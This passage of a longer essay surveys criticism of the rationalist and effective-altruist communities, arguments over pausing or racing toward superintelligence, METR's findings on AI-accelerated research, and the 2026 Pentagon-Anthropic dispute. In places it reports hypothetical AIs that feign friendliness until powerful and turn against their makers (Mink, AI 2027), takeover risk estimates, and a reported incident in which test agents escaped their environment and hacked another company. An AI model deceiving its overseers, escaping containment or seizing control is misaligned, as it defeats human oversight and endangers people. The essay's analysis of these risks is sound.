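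Their strongest evidence is about particular people and texts, and it is accurate. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. Nick Bostrom included "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children, in a 2002 list of existential risks, though he thought genetic engineering would probably overtake them. In 1996 he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, in an email to the Extropians' mailing list, where Yudkowsky and Hanson first argued about the Singularity. He apologised for the email in 2023.

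The genealogy doesn't show that the later ideas are false or that people who hold them are eugenicists. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics, and nobody rejects correlation for that reason. Members' current beliefs are better evidence. Critics can cite the 2022 LessWrong census, where respondents were nearly neutral on "human biodiversity", but they have nothing similar to cite for effective altruists who buy malaria nets for African children.

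Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Bridges and drugs are tested against a specified purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no specified purpose, so nobody can properly test whether it is safe. They prefer narrow systems built for defined tasks. Karnofsky had preferred tools to agents in 2012 for partly similar reasons.

Brennan's reply, *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts that the term helps outsiders see assumptions that people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both think that AI will transform the world and that human minds aren't unique. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find remarkably alike. But the two parties have different programmes despite their shared democratic assumptions, and many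 effective altruists who fear AI reject transhumanism.

Torres also objects to the thought experiments, such as letting many people die for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. Brennan answers that philosophers discuss repugnant cases all the time, and that effective altruists mostly treat them as puzzles and look for ways to avoid the repugnant conclusions. Large funders spend money on both present and future people. Brennan's description fits most members, though Bankman-Fried had said he would take at least one such gamble.

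Brennan goes too far in claiming that the real dispute is about facts and that philosophy hardly matters. A donor who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction, but still prefers funding AI safety to funding bed nets, needs a philosophical reason such as longtermism. Critics who think the risk is low are therefore right to ask about the philosophy.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that researchers who study bias and discrimination regard the AI safety community as cloistered and dominated by highly educated white men, who may overlook harms they are unlikely to suffer. Safety researchers complain that these critics dismiss catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments. Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel arises because the two sides disagree about how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. They also found that both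 sides support many of the same rules for AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one of them is simply a front for the industry.

### Studies of the community

Social scientists have instead studied how members come to agree with each other. In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs, ways of judging evidence and policy aims. They examined its online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions.

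They argue that these activities reinforce each other. A student reads about AI risk on a forum, takes career advice from 80,000 Hours, wins an essay prize and gets a grant to do research that the next student reads. A few donors pay for much of this, which matters even when they invite criticism. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. Insular groups rarely pay for such criticism, but the fund chose the questions and had the final say on the answers.

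Their study is qualitative, so it can show how insularity might distort the community's judgement but not how much. An insular group can still be right, and members did predict rapid progress in AI when most outside experts didn't. That success is a reason to take their other forecasts more seriously, though not to accept them all.

In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of "Doing Good"* (2023), the anthropologist Mollie Gleiberman argues that effective altruists presented global poverty to the public and new recruits while the core community was concerned with AI and transhumanism from the beginning, an agenda "hidden in plain sight". She is right that those ideas were there early, since Karnofsky heard them in 2007. But he took years to accept them, and few respondents to the 2015 EA Survey called AI a top priority. It seems more likely that a minority persuaded the others than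 that a core group hid its agenda, although charities still had an obvious reason to feature malaria nets prominently.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) builds on these criticisms, drawing on Ahmed's study and the TESCREAL paper. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

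Much of that gap comes from how Silva sorted the papers. Each paper could go into only one category. Silva defined ethics as research on harms such as discrimination, and safety as research on misalignment, misuse and catastrophe, so a paper about racial bias would almost always count as ethics. The growth of safety research is a more reliable finding, and so is the small number of papers focused on race that described the harm in safety terms, three of 254. Most people who publish safety papers at these conferences have no known connection to Berkeley, so the figures are evidence about a research field more than about the rationalists.

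Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller mapped co-authorship among AI safety and AI ethics researchers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Ethics researchers are therefore fairly insular too, which makes it harder to treat insularity as a sign of a cult.

### A cult or a close professional network

Scholars disagree about how to define a cult, but they usually look for a leader or doctrine that members can't question, isolation from outsiders, secrecy, heavy demands and severe consequences for leaving. A close professional network may have its own jargon, a few powerful funders and many marriages between colleagues, but its members can contradict their seniors and leave without losing everything.

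| Sign of a cult | The wider milieu | Leverage's worst-affected groups, as Brennan describes them |
|---|---|---|
| Unquestionable authority | Members attack leaders and core ideas in public | No single leader to blame, but shared theories governed daily life |
| Isolation | 65% of LessWrong census respondents attend no meetups | Many lived, worked and dated within the organisation |
| Secrecy | Mostly public forums and published grants, with some confidential work | Research groups hid their work from each other |
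| Heavy demands | The best-known pledge is a voluntary 10% of income | Debugging sessions lasted many hours |
| Cost of leaving | Low for most; high where job, home and friends overlap | High; some former members felt helpless outside |

By these tests, the wider milieu is not a cult, but some groups inside it were cults or came close. The figures for the milieu come mostly from worldwide surveys, though, and a blog reader in Ohio can leave far more easily than a researcher in Berkeley whose visa, rent and social life depend on the same few people. Brennan advises members to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, and to have several friends who aren't rationalists.

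## How beliefs about superintelligence lead to political positions, 2022–2026

Two people can want the same things from government and still vote differently because one of them expects superintelligence within ten years. That person may care more about a candidate's AI policy than their party, and may think a climate target for 2080 matters little because the world will have ended or changed beyond recognition by then. Longtermists have their own reasons for ranking AI first, but someone who considers only people alive today can reach the same position.

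### What a small cut in risk is worth

Suppose a law would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points, or one in ten thousand. With eight billion people alive, it saves

8,000,000,000 × 0.0001 = 800,000 expected lives

Few laws on tax or schools could do as much. But laws can backfire. This one might slow down careful American companies while careless foreign ones catch up. If there is a 45% chance that it raises the risk by 0.01 points and a 55% chance that it lowers it by the same amount, the sum becomes

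0.55 × 800,000 − 0.45 × 800,000 = 80,000 expected lives

The AI law is still more likely to help than to harm, but its expected benefit has fallen by nine-tenths. A rival candidate whose health policy would save 20,000 lives a year for four years would now do as much good. Each further percentage point of doubt lowers the law's expected benefit by another 16,000 lives, and at 50% it reaches zero.

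The result also depends on whose lives the voter counts. American regulators value preventing a death at $10 million, so cutting one person's risk of dying by one in ten thousand is worth about $1,000. A voter who cares only about Americans should be indifferent between the law and a policy that makes every American $1,000 better off. If the law has a 45% chance of backfiring, it is worth only $100 per person. AI matters much more than taxes only to voters who also count the other 95% of humanity, or who think a law could cut the risk by much more than one in ten thousand.

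They often do think so. For someone whose P(doom) is 25%, the law has to remove only 1/2,500 of the danger. If their P(doom) is 0.1%, the law has to remove a tenth of it, and if it is 0.01%, the law has to remove all of it. Nobody can measure the danger or the law's effect on it, so two careful people can do this calculation correctly and get answers that differ a thousandfold.

### How speed, timing and difficulty change the politics

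People who agree that AI should be the top priority still disagree about what to do. Much of that disagreement comes from different views on how fast AI will take off and how hard alignment is.

| | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow takeoff** | Regulate AI much like other industries | Test each generation of models and slow down when the tests go badly |
| **Hard takeoff** | Get someone trustworthy there first, and keep them from seizing power | Ban it before anyone begins |

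Lawmakers can learn from accidents during a takeoff only if it is slow enough. After the veto of SB 1047, California took a year to pass a weaker replacement. At that pace, lawmakers could correct their mistakes several times during a ten-year takeoff, but not at all during a three-month one. They would have to write the rules for a fast takeoff beforehand, when the evidence for them is weakest.

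Timelines affect which institutions seem worth trying to influence. Someone who expects superintelligence in early 2028 will see no American presidential election before then, and will probably lobby the current president and existing AI companies. With six elections before 2050, someone who expects it that year has time to train researchers or wait for public opinion to change.

### The case for stopping

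In a March 2023 Time article, partly reproduced in the EA Forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long as the more than 60 years AI research had taken to reach its current state. People in other fields learn from their failures, he argued, but a failure with superhuman AI would kill everyone. He wanted to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exemption for governments or armies, and to cap the computing power used for training, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improved. He thought nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to enforce these measures, by airstrikes if necessary.

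One commenter replied that the plan made sense if P(doom) was above 99%, as Yudkowsky seemed to believe, and was "absolutely insane" below 20%. But whether it makes sense also depends on how likely a ban is to work. Suppose enforcing it adds a 5% chance of a nuclear war that kills half of humanity. That is 200 million expected deaths, equivalent to 2.5 percentage points of extinction risk. At a P(doom) of 99%, the ban is justified if it has at least a one in 40 chance of preventing the catastrophe. At 10% it needs a one in four chance, which is demanding but not insane. At 1%, even a perfect ban isn't justified. Another commenter pointed out that Israel had bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria without starting a war, but neither country had nuclear weapons.

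Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the full argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, they write, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*). Their reason is that developers train an AI until it behaves well instead of writing its aims, and can't see what aims it has acquired. Evolution "trained" humans to reproduce, but it gave them a jumble of drives such as hunger, lust and ambition, and people now use contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a chatbot called Mink, trained to keep users chatting. Mink has every reason to seem friendly until it is powerful, but then it may find that it prefers artificial chat partners to people, or strings of nonsense that trigger the same response more strongly.

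The comparison with evolution shows that an AI could end up with aims its makers never chose. It is weaker evidence that the makers can't correct those aims, since evolution has no equivalent to inspecting or retraining a model. Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would really defeat humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. Scott Alexander, whose own P(doom) is below 25%, presses the last point in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. In the book's disaster scenario, an invented technique suddenly makes an AI much smarter when it runs on more chips. Alexander complains that this assumes the sudden jump that moderates like him doubt.

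MIRI has also made a case aimed at moderates. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, because the nuclear industry guards against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They propose a treaty led by the United States and China, with these rules:

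- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 order made companies report to the government. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times the proposed limit.
- Inspectors monitor training runs above 10²² operations.
- Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
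- Research that leads towards superintelligence is illegal.

The last rule is the most controversial. The reason for it is that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, after five years a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 243 (3⁵) times as many. If the research continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous.

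Moderates ask why governments shouldn't wait until the danger is clearer. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict which training run will produce a dangerous model. Once one exists, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains it, which takes much more intrusive surveillance. Scher and colleagues also think a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months of an American pause, so a pause has to be global, though they admit that no government is ready to sign such an agreement.

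Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* objects that a ban could deprive people of tools, such as a universal vaccine, that they need against other disasters. The treaty would allow existing models and specialised medical ones, so the loss would be smaller than the article suggests. It would still be large if general AI proved both safe and much better at medicine than the permitted models.

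In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signers included Hinton and Bengio, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The condition about public support also addresses a concern missing from Yudkowsky's article, that most people might not want a superintelligence even if it were technically safe.

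### The case for pacing

Paul Christiano, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave the best-known argument for a gradual takeoff in a 2018 essay. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that is still enormously valuable, and companies will already be making money from it. He predicted that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. That four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history.

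Yudkowsky had pointed to the leap from chimpanzees to humans as evidence of sudden jumps. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to invent technology, whereas AI companies are trying to build useful systems and will notice anything that works. He still put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023. But if the danger grows in visible steps, it makes sense to test each model and require stronger safeguards as the results get worse. A research centre that Christiano founded started a team to run such tests, and that team became METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley.

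Alexander says the moderates want to keep companies honest and open, help responsible ones stay in the race, and study what AIs want, so that people can decide what to do when the threat is clearer. MIRI's staff think this is as inadequate as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Alexander estimates that they put the chance of extinction at around 95% to 99%, and they don't expect a warning big enough to make everyone act.

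The scenario *AI 2027* falls between these positions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Alexander and others. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, and its staff then find signs that their best AI is working against them. A committee must decide whether to keep using it, with a Chinese rival a few months behind. In one ending, the committee keeps using the AI, which kills nearly everyone. According to the passage quoted in Marcus, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, what is left by 2035 includes human-like creatures that the AI has bred to sit in offices and approve of everything it does. In the other ending, the company slows down, returns to a model it can understand and regains control. Humanity survives, and a handful of people are in charge of the most powerful technology on Earth.

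Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, calls it effective fiction and complains that AI 2027 asserts its main premise, that AI will soon outdo the Industrial Revolution, without arguing for it. The story's precise dates do suggest more confidence than its authors had. In January 2026 one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 10% chance of arriving after 2195.

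### The case for getting there first

Other people who take superintelligence seriously want democracies to build it before dictatorships do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could take time to work on safety, whereas one that was only weeks ahead would have to cut corners. The same year, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of chips, deny them to adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that joined. Both men think a misaligned AI would be a disaster, but they also fear that a tyrant could use an aligned one to stay in power permanently.

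The value of a lead over China depends on how hard alignment is. If a careful company needs an extra three months to make its system safe, a six-month lead is enough. If it needs thirty years, as Yudkowsky suggested, six months is one-sixtieth of the time required, and it hardly matters who is ahead. A country that tries to lengthen its lead also gives its rival a reason to hurry. Sharma and Monalisa observe in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that every company can believe it is acting responsibly even when the race as a whole is irresponsible.

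Even a careful developer that succeeded in building superintelligence would have enormous power. Scher and colleagues estimate that under present conditions perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. They cite this estimate in reply to critics who call their proposed treaty authoritarian. They concede that governments could abuse a system for tracking chips and researchers, but think that letting a company's leaders win the race is a greater threat to democracy. Supporters of the race can answer that elected governments could take control before a company's leaders do, though that assumes a government that is quick enough and trustworthy.

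### What AI safety leaders believe

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, asked attendees for their forecasts. Fifty-nine people agreed to have their answers published. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

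| | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |

Nine of the 59 put the risk at 70% or more. Some of them didn't think disempowerment would necessarily be bad, and one put extinction itself below 10%. The median of 25% can't be used directly to calculate lives saved, because it includes outcomes in which everybody lives but AIs make the decisions.

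Among the 59 AI safety leaders surveyed, those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later wanted to spend less. Overall, 43 of the 59 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power. AI safety began with mathematics, but when the organisers asked which areas most needed extra resources, the respondents ranked advocacy and policy near the top and technical safety research tenth out of 14.

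The organisers chose whom to invite, and people who doubt the danger rarely work on preventing it. One critic guessed that the invited circle represented about 30% of thinking on the subject, and complained that attendees had received essays promoting the priority that came out on top. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading them. Other groups' answers vary much more. In an earlier forecasting tournament, experts and skilled amateur forecasters estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at anywhere from less than one in a million to 37%, even after excluding the most extreme 5% of estimates at each end.

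### Is a takeoff under way?

The 2008 debate about an intelligence explosion stalled because nobody could measure how much AI speeds up AI research. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, tried to estimate the returns to research effort. Their key quantity, *r*, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, each doubling in efficiency also doubles the speed of research, and the next doubling takes

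2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. When *r* is 1, progress is steady. Davidson and Houlden's best guess was about 1.2, which makes each doubling 11% quicker than the one before. If the first took three months, all the later ones would fit into about two more years, unless the software ran into some limit first. But they thought *r* could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4 each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last, and progress fizzles out.

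Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to study whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Two reasonable ways of setting up the calculation gave opposite answers. The studies of 2025 therefore ruled out neither a hard takeoff nor a slow one.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, provided more direct evidence. METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The certainty of that figure depends on the method, according to quotations and summaries in The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its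 own development?* and Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main statistical estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

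Anthropic's employees said that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with a pace that has only doubled. They may be exaggerating, or AI may be speeding up only part of the work. If 55% of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the overall pace would double. Even if that 55% took no time at all, the pace would be only 2.2 times the original, and going faster would require automating the rest. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, and it wasn't confident.

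If Anthropic's pace stays at twice the old rate for three years, it will make six years' worth of progress, which isn't yet an explosion. If the pace doubles again each year, it will make 14 years' worth (2 + 4 + 8). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the second possibility very seriously. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) He thinks the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, and that, by simple extrapolation, full self-improvement may be less than a year away.

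In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws the opposite conclusion from data on how companies' own staff use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the models could handle tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* forecast was over 100 times too high. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speed-up. Part of the disagreement is over whether to measure models on benchmarks, which consist of tidy tasks with clear answers, or, as Naam does, on the messy work that researchers actually give them.

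METR found a similar gap in its own tests. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the models designed new tests of AI ability, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has made models much better at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder to use on tasks like these, where success is hard to define.

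In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a speed set by people and organisations. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, so they would rather reform the trials and make society more resilient than try to hold back AI itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse, for instance by adding to inequality.

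The argument that institutions will adopt AI slowly is probably right about hospitals and courts. It applies less well to AI companies, which can change their own procedures quickly and have strong reasons to do so. An AI can help build its successor before the rest of the economy adopts it, and some harms, such as cyberattacks, don't require anyone's cooperation.

So far the evidence fits Christiano's picture better than Yudkowsky's. The acceleration has taken a year or more, at a large company whose rivals are close behind, and outsiders have noticed it. A gradual start could still lead to a sudden jump, particularly if AI takes over the parts of research it now does badly. The public saw only part of METR's evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing it would show competitors how to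 go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His concern is reasonable, but voters and lawmakers benefit from a slow takeoff only if they can see it happening.

### Objections to putting AI first

Fear of catastrophe has led to terrible policies before. Alexander gives the example of overpopulation, which governments tried to prevent by forcibly sterilising millions of people. This precedent should especially trouble anyone who expects a hard takeoff. One of the main reasons to wait for an election is that it lets a country correct its mistakes, and a person who thinks there will be no time for corrections no longer has that reason. On the EA Forum, several readers of Yudkowsky's Time article urged each other not to treat his alarm as permission for extreme action.

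The people who want to stop AI have mostly relied on ordinary politics. Yudkowsky and Soares tell readers to persuade their colleagues, protest and vote. The charge of acting undemocratically applies more to the companies, because a treaty needs the consent of governments, while a company can start a training run without asking anybody, even if its own leaders consider it dangerous.

A second complaint is that superintelligence draws attention away from everything else. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* asks who controls today's systems, who checks their output and who answers for the damage. It compares the alarm to the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail at the start of 2000. But engineers prevented most of those failures by taking the warnings seriously, so the comparison can also support the alarm. Donovan (2025), in *What Happens When 'Superintelligence'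 Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?*, attacks people who say that society should bet on AI because it will then solve climate change. He points out that even a superintelligence would need measurements of the world, which somebody has to pay for now.

Donovan's criticism is strong against investors who promise that AI will fix everything, but weaker against people who want to slow AI down, since the latter aren't asking anyone to stop cutting emissions. Single-issue voters do give something up, however, because they accept a candidate's policies on everything else for the sake of an AI law. If the law does nothing, they still get those policies, without the 800,000 expected lives that were supposed to make up for them.

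Finally, people may choose their forecast to suit their politics. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi trace today's debate to the science fiction of the 1990s and find it scandalous that the dream still shapes the debate. Alexander suspects that most people dismiss the danger because taking it seriously would be inconvenient. He imagines a sceptic replying that every young person needs a crusade to save the world, and that Alexander happened to find AI in his twenties. Someone whose company is worth hundreds of billions of dollars also has a strong financial reason to believe that nobody can stop AI and that careful people should therefore build it.

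The history of these communities gives some evidence that the forecasts came before the political positions. Yudkowsky expected a sudden leap to superintelligence when he wanted to speed it up, and he still expected one after he decided that it would probably kill everyone. But Alexander and Yudkowsky both expect superintelligence and want very different laws, so Mowshowitz oversimplifies when he claims in *The Three AI Pills* that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do.

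People's predictions are better evidence of their sincerity than what they say about their own motives. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If worried people believed whatever made their cause look urgent, they would probably have guessed too high.

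## The campaign to slow AI and the clash with the Trump administration, 2026

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Fourteen months later the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court and posting slogans against effective altruism. A dispute over how the military may use AI had merged with one over whether anyone should slow AI down.

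### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but still refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. Both limits existed only in the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't directly see what the Pentagon did with the model.

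Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Dario Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", then gave the company three days to drop its limits on Claude's use. If it refused, he threatened either to label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

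Two days later Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary but thought current models too unreliable to run them. He also argued that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

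On 27 February President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply chain label the same day, and Anthropic received formal notice on 4 March.

Commentators soon linked the dispute to effective altruism. Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* argued that effective altruists believe their moral calculations entitle them to overrule elected governments. It also noted that Anthropic had just loosened its safety policy, citing competition, and had taken money from Qatar. Both are fair reasons to doubt that Anthropic will keep its principles under commercial pressure. But the company kept these two limits even though dropping them would have saved it a great deal of business.

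The limits are not specific to effective altruism either. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists groups that filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the libertarian Cato Institute, retired senior officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had applied the label under two different laws, so Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, once in California and once in Washington.

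In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government's whole justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude through a back door once the military had installed it. It later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining reason was that officials didn't trust a company that criticised them in the press. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a risk. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, though she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers.

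The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", according to the Associated Press's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). As Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains, the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That is true of every AI developer, so the decision gives the Pentagon broad discretion. However, the majority also cited tasks that Claude had refused and the unresolved contract dispute.

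Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim, so the two courts not only ruled on different laws but also disagree on the central question.

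On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A think tank allied with Trump urged the judges to refuse, using the company's own warnings about frontier AI against it (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The administration also opposed the request (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

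Despite the dispute, Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at almost $2 trillion. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, complaining about the timing. CNBC also reported that the military had used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

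### From a security incident to a call for a slowdown

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into another company's systems. On 28 July employees of the leading American labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. According to the Stanford Review, 1,300 people signed it.

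Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. In a post on X, he accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, and wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. DataRepublican, a conservative writer who traces the funding of nonprofits, said the post had received 170 million views.

Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he urged the government and the American labs to limit the speed of development together. Anthropic's founders had entered the race on the theory that nobody could stop it, so the essay was a large change of position. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed it within hours, but this required little of them, because each company was agreeing to slow down only if its rivals did. Later that month Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council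 that no company or country could manage the risks alone, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026).

Amodei gave details in a second essay in November. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. His plan is therefore close to what the moderates want, which is to test each generation of models, and much less restrictive than the treaty Yudkowsky's institute proposed.

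### The official attack

Trump rejected the warnings at once. On 14 September he told Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax". The Pentagon then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Singer, who at first took the post for satire, says the slogan was printed over a picture of Trump saluting.

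Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations with ties to the movement. Hegseth called the philosophy "defective altruism", and the Pentagon promised that the United States would never be "an effective-altruist country". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

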